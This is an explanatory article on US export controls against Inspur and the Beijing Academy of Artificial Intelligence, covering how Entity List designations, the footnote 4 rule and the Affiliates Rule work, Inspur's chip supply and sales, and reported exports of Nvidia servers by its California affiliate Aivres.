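# The US Entity List actions against Inspur and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

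## How an Entity List designation works

The Entity List is a US government list of foreign companies, institutes and individuals that may not receive goods, software or technology under US export jurisdiction without a license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it writes and enforces. The EAR cover exports of commercial items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS added the Chinese server maker Inspur Group to the list in March 2023. In March 2025 it added six Inspur subsidiaries and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute.

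Inspur Group is based in Jinan, in the eastern province of Shandong. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the order covering the subsidiaries, describes the group as "China's leading cloud computing and big data service provider". The subsidiary that matters most for export controls is Inspur Electronic Information Industry Co. (Inspur Electronic, also called IEIT Systems), a server maker listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. Server makers buy most of their processors from other companies, so a rule about who may sell to Inspur directly affects its supply of parts.

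BAAI, known in Chinese as Zhiyuan, is a non-profit institute in Beijing's Haidian district that develops large AI models. BIS listed it together with Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology Co., a company with an address on the same floor of the same building.

### Who decides, and on what standard

Under section 744.11 of the EAR, BIS may list a foreign party when there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has been, is, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This is a low bar, since BIS doesn't need proof and a future risk is enough. *Control Policy* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, even allows a listing for circumstances outside the party's control, such as a home government that keeps blocking US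 inspections of where exported goods ended up.

Section 744.11 gives five examples of conduct that can justify a listing, including supporting terrorism, supplying conventional weapons against US interests and obstructing an inspection. Other conduct can also qualify, and in the Inspur and BAAI orders BIS relied on the general standard without citing any of the examples. It gave its reasons in a few sentences each time and published no underlying evidence. BIS cannot use the section to list a US person.

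The End-User Review Committee decides which parties are on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, whose other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add a party and a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. Under the full procedure, reprinted by the trade-rules website CustomsMobile, any member department can propose a listing, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all its members agree to postpone. A department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. When the Treasury does not take part, three of the four departments are therefore enough to add a company, and any one of them can block its removal unless the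 decision is overturned on appeal.

BIS does not have to warn a party before listing it, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, exempts these orders from the usual requirements of advance notice and public comment. The March 2025 order took effect on March 25 and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, three days later. Only goods already on their way aboard a carrier on March 25 could continue under the old rules, until April 24.

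A listed party can ask in writing for removal, a right that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) made explicit in the regulations. The request goes to the committee's chair, with reasons and supporting information, and every member department votes on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* allows removal if the party has stopped the activity and is unlikely to resume it, or no longer poses a significant risk. The committee's decision is final and cannot be appealed within the export control system. *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the committee as historically reluctant to grant removals.

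### What a listing forbids and what it leaves alone

The license requirement for Inspur Group, the six subsidiaries and BAAI covers all items "subject to the EAR", and most of a listing's force comes from the breadth of that phrase. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies it to everything physically in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now. The phrase also covers foreign-made goods whose controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value, which is 25 percent for most goods going to China.

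The license requirement covers even ordinary goods that BIS has not put on its control list, which it labels EAR99. Most Chinese companies could buy an American-made cooling fan without a license, but the seller needs one if Inspur Electronic buys the fan, handles it on the way to someone else, or ends up using it after another company bought it. License exceptions, the standing permissions that let exporters skip an application, are almost entirely unavailable for sales to listed parties.

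Under the *General Prohibitions* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), people may trade without a license unless the regulations affirmatively require one. A listing therefore does not freeze bank accounts or seize property. Asset freezes come from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, through a different list. Being on the Entity List does not by itself stop an American company from buying an Inspur server or paying Inspur for it. Published information, published software and the results of fundamental research mostly fall outside the EAR, so BAAI's staff can still read American papers and download open-source code. In guidance from the 2000s, however, BIS told exporters that transactions outside a listing's scope were not prohibited but carried a red flag.

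The largest thing an Entity List designation did not restrict was rented computing power. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, so a Chinese company could use chips in a foreign data center that it could not have imported, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap by requiring a license to ship advanced chips to a data center if the shipper knows that the center will provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for chips. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. The rule applies to both listed and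 unlisted Chinese companies because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters.

When a license is required, the chance of getting one depends on the review standard in the party's entry. BIS listed Inspur Group in 2023 under a presumption of denial and gave BAAI the same standard in 2025. The six Inspur subsidiaries got a policy of denial. Under a presumption of denial, the reviewing departments refuse by default, but an applicant can in principle persuade them to approve the license. A policy of denial is stricter because the decision to refuse is already settled. BIS defines neither phrase in the two orders, and it is hard to tell how much they differ in practice.

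Some listed companies get a more lenient license review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), the order that listed Inspur Group, promised three Chinese genetics companies a case-by-case review of items needed to detect and treat infectious disease. Inspur Group got no such exception, and neither did its subsidiaries or BAAI two years later. In the bureau's *Commerce Adds 37 to Entity List for Unsafeguarded Nuclear and Missile-Related Activities* (2023), Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, explained that the government lists parties "to ensure we can scrutinize their transactions". That understates the restriction on Inspur Group, because license applications to supply it face a presumption of denial.

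### The footnote 4 rule

The rules described so far would not cover many of the chips a server maker needs, because those chips are made outside the United States and may contain few or no American parts. BIS addresses this with a footnote 4 designation, marked by a superscript 4 in a party's entry. All the Inspur and BAAI entries have it. The designation applies section 734.9(e)(2) of the EAR, a "foreign direct product" rule that extends US jurisdiction to certain items made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. An item must meet both the rule's product test and its test for a link to a listed party. The conditions below follow the text as of April 2026.

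A product can meet its test in either of two ways:

- It is the direct product of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and that falls under one of 26 entries on the US control list. The entries cover electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security. (In November 2024 there were 18.)
- A plant outside the United States made it, and either the whole plant or a "major component" of the plant is itself the direct product of US-origin technology or software under the same 26 entries. A major component is any equipment essential to production, testing equipment included. It makes no difference whether the equipment came from a factory in the United States or elsewhere.

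Only the technology or software behind the product has to appear on the control list. The product itself can be "any item", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table*. There is no performance threshold, so the rule applies to slow chips as well as fast ones.

The link test turns on what the seller knows, and in the EAR "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. Again there are two ways to meet it:

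- The seller knows that a footnote 4 party is a party to the transaction, for instance as purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user.
- The seller knows that someone will build the item into a part, component or piece of equipment that a footnote 4 party produces, buys or orders, or will use it in developing or producing one.

(The printed regulation also extends the link to companies that listed parties own by 50 percent or more, but BIS has suspended that provision, the Affiliates Rule, until January 10, 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).)

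An item that passes both tests is subject to the EAR, and section 744.11(a)(2)(iv) requires a license to send it anywhere. Section 734.9(e)(2) still cites an older paragraph for this requirement, section 744.11(a)(2)(ii), which is now empty.

For example, a distributor in Singapore may want to sell server processors to a footnote 4 company in China. A company outside the United States designed the processors, a foundry in Taiwan made them, and they contain no American parts. They are not of US origin and have never been in the United States, so the EAR do not cover them under the basic definition. But the foundry made them with an etching machine that is the direct product of listed US-origin technology. The machine is essential to production, so it is a major component of the plant and the processors meet the product test. The sale meets the link test because the distributor knows that the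 purchaser is a footnote 4 company. The distributor therefore needs a US license, and the departments will review the application under the standard in the buyer's entry.

The distributor would still need a license if it sold instead to an unlisted assembly plant, knowing that the plant would put the processors into servers the footnote 4 company had ordered. The footnote 4 rule does not apply if the buyer is an unlisted company with no connection to any footnote 4 party, or if the buyer is on the Entity List without footnote 4. BIS listed Suzhou Centec, a Chinese chip company, without footnote 4 in the same March 2023 order as Inspur Group. The license requirement for Centec covered all items subject to the EAR, but the footnote 4 rule did not expand which items were subject to the EAR.

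### Controls on a buyer and controls on a chip

The Entity List restricts named parties, and for a footnote 4 party it applies to almost anything the party might buy. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted advanced chips for China as a whole, beginning with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. Under those controls, a seller needs a license to send a chip to any buyer in China if the chip's performance puts it in one of the advanced computing categories. The controls have their own foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(h), so they too apply to chips made in Taiwan. In the November 2024 version of the Bureau's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, that rule also covered shipments anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

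An unlisted Chinese buyer therefore faces only the chip controls (unless the seller knows of a military or supercomputer use, which other sections of the EAR cover). A listed buyer faces the chip controls and the listing together. The difference shows in what each can buy from a foundry in Taiwan that uses US equipment:

| Item made in Taiwan with US equipment | Unlisted Chinese buyer | Listed, without footnote 4 | Listed, with footnote 4 |
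|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server processor, no US parts | No license needed | No license needed | License needed because of the listing |
| Advanced AI accelerator | License needed because of the chip | License needed on both grounds | License needed on both grounds |

For a footnote 4 company like Inspur Electronic, the listing makes the most difference for the items in the top row, because it extends the license requirement to ordinary processors, memory, network cards and cooling fans. The most powerful accelerators would have needed a license anyway, but the listing makes the review of those applications harder, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the standard in a party's entry on top of any other review policy in the EAR. The two controls also apply independently. If BIS relaxed the performance limits for China, sellers would still need a license to supply Inspur,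 and if the committee took BAAI off the list, the limits on advanced chips for Chinese buyers would still apply to the institute.

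## The two Inspur listings and the question of subsidiaries

The first Inspur listing took effect on March 2, 2023, in an order that added 37 parties to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grouped Inspur with five other Chinese bodies: 4Paradigm, an AI software company; Loongson Technology, which designs processors; the National Research Center for Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology; the Qingdao National Laboratory of Marine Science and Technology; and the Wuxi Institute of Advanced Technology. BIS said it listed all six because they had acquired, or tried to acquire, US-origin items "in support of" China's military modernization. All six got a presumption of denial and a footnote 4 designation.

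BIS named no military customer, project or product for any of the Inspur companies in the order. It gave more detail about Suzhou Centec, citing purchases for People's Liberation Army programs and sales to customers already on the Entity List. It also said that one of the two Centec companies hosted military exhibitions and advertised military uses for its products. Yet Centec got the narrower restriction, without footnote 4. The amount of detail BIS publishes is therefore a poor guide to how seriously it takes a case, and the short explanation doesn't show that it had little evidence against Inspur. But nobody outside the government can check the charge against Inspur from the order alone.

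In 浪潮信息's *2024 年年度报告* (2025), the annual report of the server maker Inspur Electronic, five unnamed customers account for 74 percent of sales, and the largest for almost 32 percent. The company says it has installed liquid-cooled servers in bulk in sectors including internet services, finance, telecommunications, education and research. This suggests a mostly commercial business, but military buyers could easily be among the smaller customers or be buying through a research institute.

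### A listed parent and an unlisted server maker

The 2023 order named Inspur Group but not Inspur Electronic, the company that makes the servers. At that time an Entity List entry applied only to the named party, not to companies that party owned, so a chip supplier had to work out when a sale to Inspur Electronic also involved the parent.

If Inspur Electronic wanted ordinary processors for a server that it would sell to an unrelated internet company, the parent's listing did not require the supplier to get a license to sell them. The supplier did need one if it knew that Inspur Group had ordered the server, or if the group took part in the transaction, for example by receiving the shipment along the way.

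On paper, the two companies are separate. In its 2025 annual report, *2025 年年度报告* (2026), Inspur Electronic (浪潮信息) describes its staff, assets, accounts and purchasing as independent of its controlling shareholder and states that it does not depend on that shareholder. But a supplier could easily find links between them. One of Inspur Electronic's directors also chaired another Inspur company and drew his pay from a related company. The 2024 annual report lists more than 70 related companies, nearly all of them sister companies under the same group, and any of these might in principle have been buying for the parent.

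Inspur Group's registered address is 1036 Langchao Road in Jinan. On March 28, 2023, less than four weeks after the group was listed, Inspur Electronic's shareholders approved moving its registered address to 801 Caoshanling South Road. The company may have been trying to distance itself from its listed parent, though the timing could be a coincidence. When BIS eventually listed Inspur Electronic, it gave both addresses.

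### The 2025 order

BIS took just over two years to close the gap. The second order, effective March 25, 2025, named six companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security described as subsidiaries of Inspur Group:

- Inspur Electronic Information Industry Co., the server maker
- Inspur (Beijing) Electronic Information Industry Co.
- Inspur Electronic Information (Hong Kong) Co.
- Inspur (HK) Electronics Co.
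- Inspur Software Co.
- Inspur Taiwan

The grounds were narrower than in 2023. BIS wrote that the six had contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers "for military end use", particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire US-origin items for supercomputer projects. But it said those projects were for the Chinese government "and/or" military, so the wording would also cover a supercomputer built for a civilian ministry. BIS again identified no machine, customer or date. In the same order, it gave slightly more detail about four other companies, including the server maker Nettrix, saying they had supplied manufacturing capacity to Sugon, a maker of high-performance servers that BIS had listed in 2019 for building supercomputers used by the military.

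The government's public statement was even less precise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) announced 80 additions to the list. Twelve were the parties named in the AI and supercomputing order: the six Inspur companies, Nettrix and the other three, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with its affiliate. The bureau wrote that the twelve served end users in China "with close ties to the country's military-industrial complex". A customer can have such ties without using a particular computer for military work. In the same statement, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick spoke of keeping "our most advanced technologies" out of hostile hands, although the license requirement also covers ordinary parts.

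BIS gave the subsidiaries a stricter policy of denial but did not extend it to Inspur Group. The supercomputer charge probably explains the difference, because Nettrix and the three companies listed with it also got a policy of denial. The committee's voting rules may also have contributed, since changing the parent's entry would have required a unanimous vote.

BIS also made the new entries harder for exporters to overlook. The Inspur Electronic entry has eight aliases and 19 addresses, including a mirror factory in Hong Kong. Several of these look like different translations of one Chinese name. Inspur's Chinese name, "Langchao", means "wave", and the addresses include number 1036 on Inspur Road, Wave Road and Langchao Road. Exporters check customers against the list by name and address, so a missing spelling can let a shipment through. BIS was also stricter about shipments already on their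 way, giving them 30 days in 2025 after setting no deadline in 2023.

Inspur Electronic said little about the listing in its formal disclosures for 2025. Under "other significant matters", it stated that it had nothing to explain, and it reported no major litigation, so it had apparently not gone to court over the listing. In a note on staffing, the company wrote that changes in the external business environment had led it to rearrange its business structure and legal entities. It added nine subsidiaries during the year, liquidated one and sold another. The company did not connect these changes to the US listing, but new subsidiaries are important when a restriction applies by name.

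### The Affiliates Rule

BIS tried to address unnamed subsidiaries generally through the Affiliates Rule, which it published on September 30, 2025. Under the rule's 50 percent ownership test, a supplier must check who owns a customer as well as the customer's name.

The rule was in effect for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for one year, starting November 10, 2025. In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. It had not yet considered the public comments on the rule and deferred them to a later rulemaking, so the rule could still change. When the suspension ends, the original version will take effect again unless BIS acts before then.

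The 50 percent test would not have solved the original Inspur problem. At the end of 2024, a few months before the second listing, Inspur Group held 32.32 percent of Inspur Electronic, with 31.93 percent held directly and 0.39 percent through a wholly owned company. A year later its direct stake had risen to 32.12 percent and its total stake to 32.51 percent, partly because the group bought shares and partly because Inspur Electronic cancelled some of its own.

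Inspur Group's third of the shares is enough to control Inspur Electronic, because the rest are so widely spread. The company had about 289,000 shareholders at the end of 2025, and the second-largest held 2.40 percent. BIS therefore had good reason to call it a subsidiary, but the Affiliates Rule depends on ownership of at least 50 percent, not on control. Even if the rule had been in force in 2023, the parent's listing would not have covered Inspur Electronic, and BIS would still have had to list it by name.

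Inspur Software is even further below the threshold. Inspur Software Technology, a holding company that Inspur Group owns outright, held 19.09 percent of Inspur Software until October 2025, when it raised its stake to 25 percent by buying 25.53 million new shares for about 279 million yuan (浪潮科技, *浪潮软件股份有限公司详式权益变动报告书*, 2025). The Shanghai stock exchange and China's securities regulator approved the purchase after the US listing, which does not restrict investment between Chinese companies.

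Inspur Group's ultimate controller, according to Inspur Software Technology, is the agency that manages state-owned companies for the Shandong provincial government. The Affiliates Rule extends a listing only to companies the listed party owns, so listing Inspur Group does not cover the agency or the other companies the agency controls.

The table shows the test's results for some companies in the chain, based on stakes from the filings for October and December 2025. "Yes" in the last column means that ownership alone would bring the company under the restrictions once the rule is in force.

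| Company | Listed owner and its stake | Named in the 2023 or 2025 order? | Meets the 50 percent test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspur Electronic | Inspur Group, 32.51% | Yes | No |
| Inspur Software | Inspur Group, 25.00% through a holding company | Yes | No |
| Inspur Software Technology | Inspur Group, 100% | No | Yes |
| Inspur Digital Enterprise | Inspur Group, 53.92% | No | Yes |
| Inspur (Beijing) Electronic | Inspur Electronic, 100% | Yes | Yes |
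| Jinan Dongfang Lianhe | Inspur Electronic, 100% | No | Yes |
| Inspur Power Commercial Systems | Inspur Electronic, 51% | No | Yes |

The rule would thus have its largest effect on Inspur Electronic's subsidiaries. The company's 2025 annual report gives a partial list of 19, and the company owns at least 51 percent of each. BIS listed Inspur Electronic itself, but the 2025 order named only the Beijing company among these subsidiaries. It left out Jinan Dongfang Lianhe, one of Inspur Electronic's biggest operating companies, which develops, makes and sells computer hardware. Jinan Dongfang Lianhe had revenue of 43.7 billion yuan in 2024, about seven times that of the Beijing company, though such figures can include sales to other parts of Inspur.

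While the rule is suspended, a supplier does not need a license to sell an ordinary processor to Jinan Dongfang Lianhe merely because Inspur Electronic owns the company. But the footnote 4 rule still requires a license if the supplier knows that the processor will end up in an Inspur Electronic server. Since the two companies are in the same business under the same management, a supplier would find it hard to argue that it did not know where the processor was going.

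Inspur Digital Enterprise Technology, which is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, raises the same difficulty. Neither order names it, but its *Annual Report 2025* gives its office address as units B and C on the 30th floor of the Billion Centre in Kowloon Bay. BIS gives the same address for two of the subsidiaries it added to the Entity List in 2025. A shipment to that address could therefore be for a company that needs no license or for one that faces a policy of denial.

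### A subsidiary inside the United States

The Affiliates Rule might not extend Inspur Electronic's restrictions to Aivres, a California server company formerly named Inspur Systems. Aivres reportedly belongs to Inspur Electronic, although the partial list of subsidiaries in the 2025 annual report includes no American company. If Inspur Electronic owns at least half of it, Aivres meets the rule's ownership threshold. But BIS cannot use section 744.11 to list a US person, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the rule as covering "foreign" affiliates.

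Even if the Affiliates Rule were in force, an American supplier could deliver goods to a warehouse in California without an export license, because the Entity List controls only exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. Aivres would still need a license to send the goods on to Inspur Electronic, and a supplier that knew Aivres planned to do so without one could also be breaking the rules.

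Inspur Electronic set up subsidiaries in Germany, Britain and France in 2024, and BIS named none of them in the 2025 order. If Inspur Electronic owns at least half of the German company, an American supplier will need a license to ship it a server part once the rule returns, but would not need one to ship the same part to Aivres in California.

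## Inspur's reliance on Nvidia and Intel, and its trade after the listings

Inspur Electronic relies on other companies for the chips that do most of the computing in its servers. The central processors, which run ordinary software, usually come from Intel or AMD. An AI server also contains accelerators, most often from Nvidia, and these typically cost more than all its other parts together. Inspur Electronic designs the boards, cooling systems and cabinets around the chips, then assembles and installs the machines.

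In its 2024 annual report, Inspur Electronic (浪潮信息) cited Gartner and IDC data that ranked it second in the world and first in China for servers. More than 95 percent of its business is custom work, and it had cut the time from order to delivery from 15 days to between five and seven. But the cost of the machines took up about 93 percent of its server sales in 2024, and the company's net profit was about 2 percent of revenue.

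### How concentrated the supply is

Five suppliers accounted for 83 percent of Inspur Electronic's purchases in 2024, and the three largest for 72 percent. Each of the top three sold it between 28.9 and 33.2 billion yuan of goods, while the fourth-largest sold it 8.9 billion. The company does not name any of the five. Nvidia and Intel are the obvious candidates for the top three, but a memory maker or a chip distributor could also be among them. The figures show that Inspur Electronic depends on very few sellers, but not how many of them are American.

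In its list of business risks, the company wrote that a systemic failure in the supply chain would hurt it, and that it was diversifying its suppliers in response. It did not mention chips or any country.

The chipmakers have also said little. Intel briefly paused sales to Inspur in 2020, after the US Defense Department linked the company to the Chinese military, and resumed them because the department's list carried no sanctions, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US government blacklists China's largest server maker Inspur*. Nvidia declined to comment when BIS listed the subsidiaries in 2025. Reuters could not immediately determine whether American chipmakers had kept supplying the subsidiaries after 2023, according to its article *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*.

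### Sales after the first listing

Inspur Electronic's revenue fell by 5 percent in 2023, the year BIS listed its parent, and then rose by 74 percent in 2024. The company reported revenue of 46.9 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2025, up 165 percent from a year earlier, and attributed the increase to customer demand.

| Billion yuan, except margin | 2023 | 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
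| Revenue | 65.9 | 114.8 | 46.9 |
| Gross margin | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Inventories at end of period | 19.1 | 40.6 | 45.9 |
| Customers' advance payments at end of period | 1.9 | 11.3 | 16.2 |

The 2023 order did not cut Inspur Electronic off from chips. This was to be expected, because suppliers could still legally sell to an unlisted subsidiary when the parent had no part in the deal. These figures can't show the effect of the 2025 order, because it came into force six days before the quarter ended.

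Revenue growth also overstates how much the business grew. Inspur Electronic sold about 1.26 million units in both 2023 and 2024, so all of the increase in revenue came from a higher average price, most likely because more of the machines were AI servers with expensive accelerators. Gross profit, which is closer to the value the company itself adds, rose by only 19 percent in 2024.

Stockpiling could have protected Inspur Electronic for a while. In 2024 it bought roughly 129 billion yuan of goods, while the goods it sold had cost it 107 billion, so about a sixth of its purchases went into stock. The number of unsold units fell by 41 percent while the value of inventories doubled, which suggests that the stock was mostly parts. The company blamed its weak cash flow on buying ahead, but did not say whether it was preparing for sanctions. Its 11 billion yuan of prepaid orders suggest a more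 ordinary explanation, that it needed the parts to fill them.

Whatever the motive, the stock was not large compared with sales. At the end of March 2025 it was worth about as much as the goods the company had sold in the previous three months. If sales had continued at that rate without new supplies, the warehouses would have been empty by about the end of June. (The company could have made particular American chips last longer by saving them for the customers who needed them most.)

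The China-wide chip controls make the effect of the listings harder to isolate. They already kept the fastest accelerators from every buyer in China, so a shortage of those at Inspur Electronic would not necessarily have resulted from its listing. Inspur Electronic could still buy slower accelerators that fell below the limits until March 25, 2025. Demand abroad also affected its trade, as sales outside China rose from 9.5 billion to 34.1 billion yuan in 2024 and accounted for half of the year's growth.

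Chinese chips are the other possible explanation for continued growth. Inspur Electronic has designed servers that accept processors from different makers. In 2024 it led work on a specification that puts the processor on a standard module, so that a customer can change chips without replacing the main board. Its software for building AI applications supports more than 20 kinds of processor and accelerator. These designs would make it easier to replace Intel and Nvidia, but the company did not say how many servers it had sold with Chinese chips. It had three giant suppliers in 2024, which suggests that it had not diversified very far by the end of that year.

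Inspur Electronic responded to the second listing in its annual report, which was ready to publish three days later. The company said that the listing had harmed its lawful rights and that it would raise the matter with the US authorities. It also judged the overall effect on its business to be "controllable", but this was an early forecast, and the company had a reason to reassure its shareholders.

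### Whether listed companies can buy the H200

In 2025 the Trump administration approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an accelerator from the generation before Blackwell. Conditions on the approval might limit how many chips Nvidia could sell, according to a Deutsche Welle article based on Reuters reporting (德正, 2026). Beijing was also discouraging companies from buying American AI chips. Sources said in March 2026 that Nvidia had obtained Beijing's permission to sell the H200, but there were no confirmed sales at that point.

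The Inspur companies effectively can't use this route, because relaxing the controls on the chip does not change the denial standards in their Entity List entries. Unlisted competitors in China can at least apply under the more lenient policy, so the H200 decision may have made the listing more damaging to Inspur, which almost certainly can't get the chip.

Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on a US export blacklist, bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026), which drew on procurement records. A reseller inside China could have supplied the chips, so the purchase doesn't show that Washington granted a license. It was also far smaller than the thousands of chips a large server maker would need.

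### Aivres's exports

While Inspur Electronic was selling from China, Aivres, a related company in California, was buying chips that no company in China could legally import. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, the most advanced that Nvidia sold at the time.

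The newspaper's reporters examined thousands of shipping records, along with corporate documents and supply contracts, according to Asia Times. They also made site visits on both sides of the Pacific and interviewed over a dozen people, including government officials, technology executives and industry analysts. The trade data came partly from ImportGenius, which compiles shipping records. Such records are good evidence of what crossed a border and its declared value, but weaker evidence of who used the machines afterwards, so the findings about customers depend more on the contracts, visits and interviews. The newspaper found that the servers ultimately served Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

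The newspaper also found that Aivres had kept the same offices and workforce when it changed its name from Inspur Systems after the 2023 listing, and that it was still serving its Chinese parent's global business, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*. Aivres is not on the Entity List, but shipments with its name on the paperwork could still have broken the rules if Inspur Group or Inspur Electronic was the real buyer. Four officials told the newspaper that federal authorities had begun looking into Aivres, but it was not clear how far the inquiry had gone.

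Aivres's ownership is uncertain. According to Asia Times, Inspur Electronic described Aivres as a wholly owned unit in August 2023 but had stopped mentioning it by April 2024. A Chinese financial columnist quoted by Asia Times says it is now a sister company. Asia Times also cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that Inspur owns 33 percent of Aivres. But PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that the one-third stake is in Aivres's parent company. Inspur Group owns about 32 percent of Inspur Electronic, which closely matches that version, so the two accounts may describe the same shares.

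None of Inspur Electronic's five largest suppliers in 2024 was a related party, so if Aivres is a sister company, it was not one of Inspur Electronic's main sources of chips that year. Aivres's known trade was with data centers abroad.

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said in response to the New York Times findings that the company does not support diversion of its products. He said Nvidia sells only to well-known partners, which work with it to make sure that sales comply with US export controls. Aivres did not respond to the Wall Street Journal, which reported on its sales in November 2025.

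Nvidia does not appear to have dropped Aivres as a partner. In late November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) named two Chinese-owned Nvidia customers in California. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California* (2026) identifies them as Aivres and RiCloud AI, both of which are Nvidia partners. The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing. Aivres was also not among the seven companies that BIS added to the Entity List that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

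### Where the machines are

Some summaries of the New York Times investigation wrongly place the hardware in China. The headline of Free Press Journal's *Inspur Group Allegedly Bypassed US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) describes $5.6 billion in technology going to China, and Eastern Mirror reports that intermediaries diverted the exports there from Southeast Asia. The $5.6 billion is the value of exports to Southeast Asia. A customer in Beijing can use all of a server's computing capacity remotely while the server stays in a Malaysian data center.

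Coverage of an earlier case has the same problem. Aivres bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Nvidia and built them into 32 server racks. A company in Jakarta operated the racks, and INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, used them remotely. Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. But PC Gamer's headline described the chips as making "their way to China", and Asia Times summarized the Wall Street Journal's report as a case of servers diverted into China.

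Which law applies depends on where the server is. Anyone who sends a Blackwell server from Indonesia to China needs a US license, but before November 19, 2026, renting the same server to a Chinese company over the internet did not require one. A Chinese company can use the chips either way, although US authorities can put much more pressure on a data center in Jakarta, which needs replacement parts and future deliveries, than on one in Shanghai.

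Some chips reach China through smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found cases in public records and wrote that its count almost certainly understated the real volume. Its report also discusses Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that BIS listed in November 2026 over the risk of diversion. Megaspeed reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. It got its Nvidia hardware from Aivres, according to APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Adding Megaspeed's imports to Aivres's exports would therefore probably count some machines twice. A sale from Aivres to Megaspeed is also not evidence that the machines later went to China.

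### The rule of November 2026

The BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 affects this trade through two license requirements. One covers shipments to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The other covers advanced chips and servers going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for recipients that have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. The exception depends on who receives or uses the goods, so Aivres can't use it merely because it is an American exporter.

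| Transaction | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia delivers chips to Aivres inside California | No export license needed | No export license needed |
| Aivres ships an AI server to a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia | No license needed because of the destination | License needed |
| The data center rents computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies | No license needed for the rental | License needed to ship or transfer chips for this use |
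| Someone sends the server on to China | License needed | License needed |

Aivres can buy chips in California without a license, as the first row shows, because a delivery inside the state is not an export. The guidance BIS issued in May 2026 covers exports, and under it chipmakers need a license to export advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever that company is. Once Aivres has the chips, it needs a license to do almost anything with them in its main market.

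The Jakarta case would probably come under both parts of the rule today. Indonesia is one of the five countries, and INF Tech reportedly had access to 2,300 chips. About a third as many H100s, which are older and slower, would reach the remote-access threshold. BIS also adds up computing power across linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid the requirement by dividing one network among several buildings. If a data center first serves local customers and later switches to Chinese ones, the switch can require a license.

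Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS warns that those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements are contestable. Before this rule, BIS had treated rented computing power as outside the EAR.

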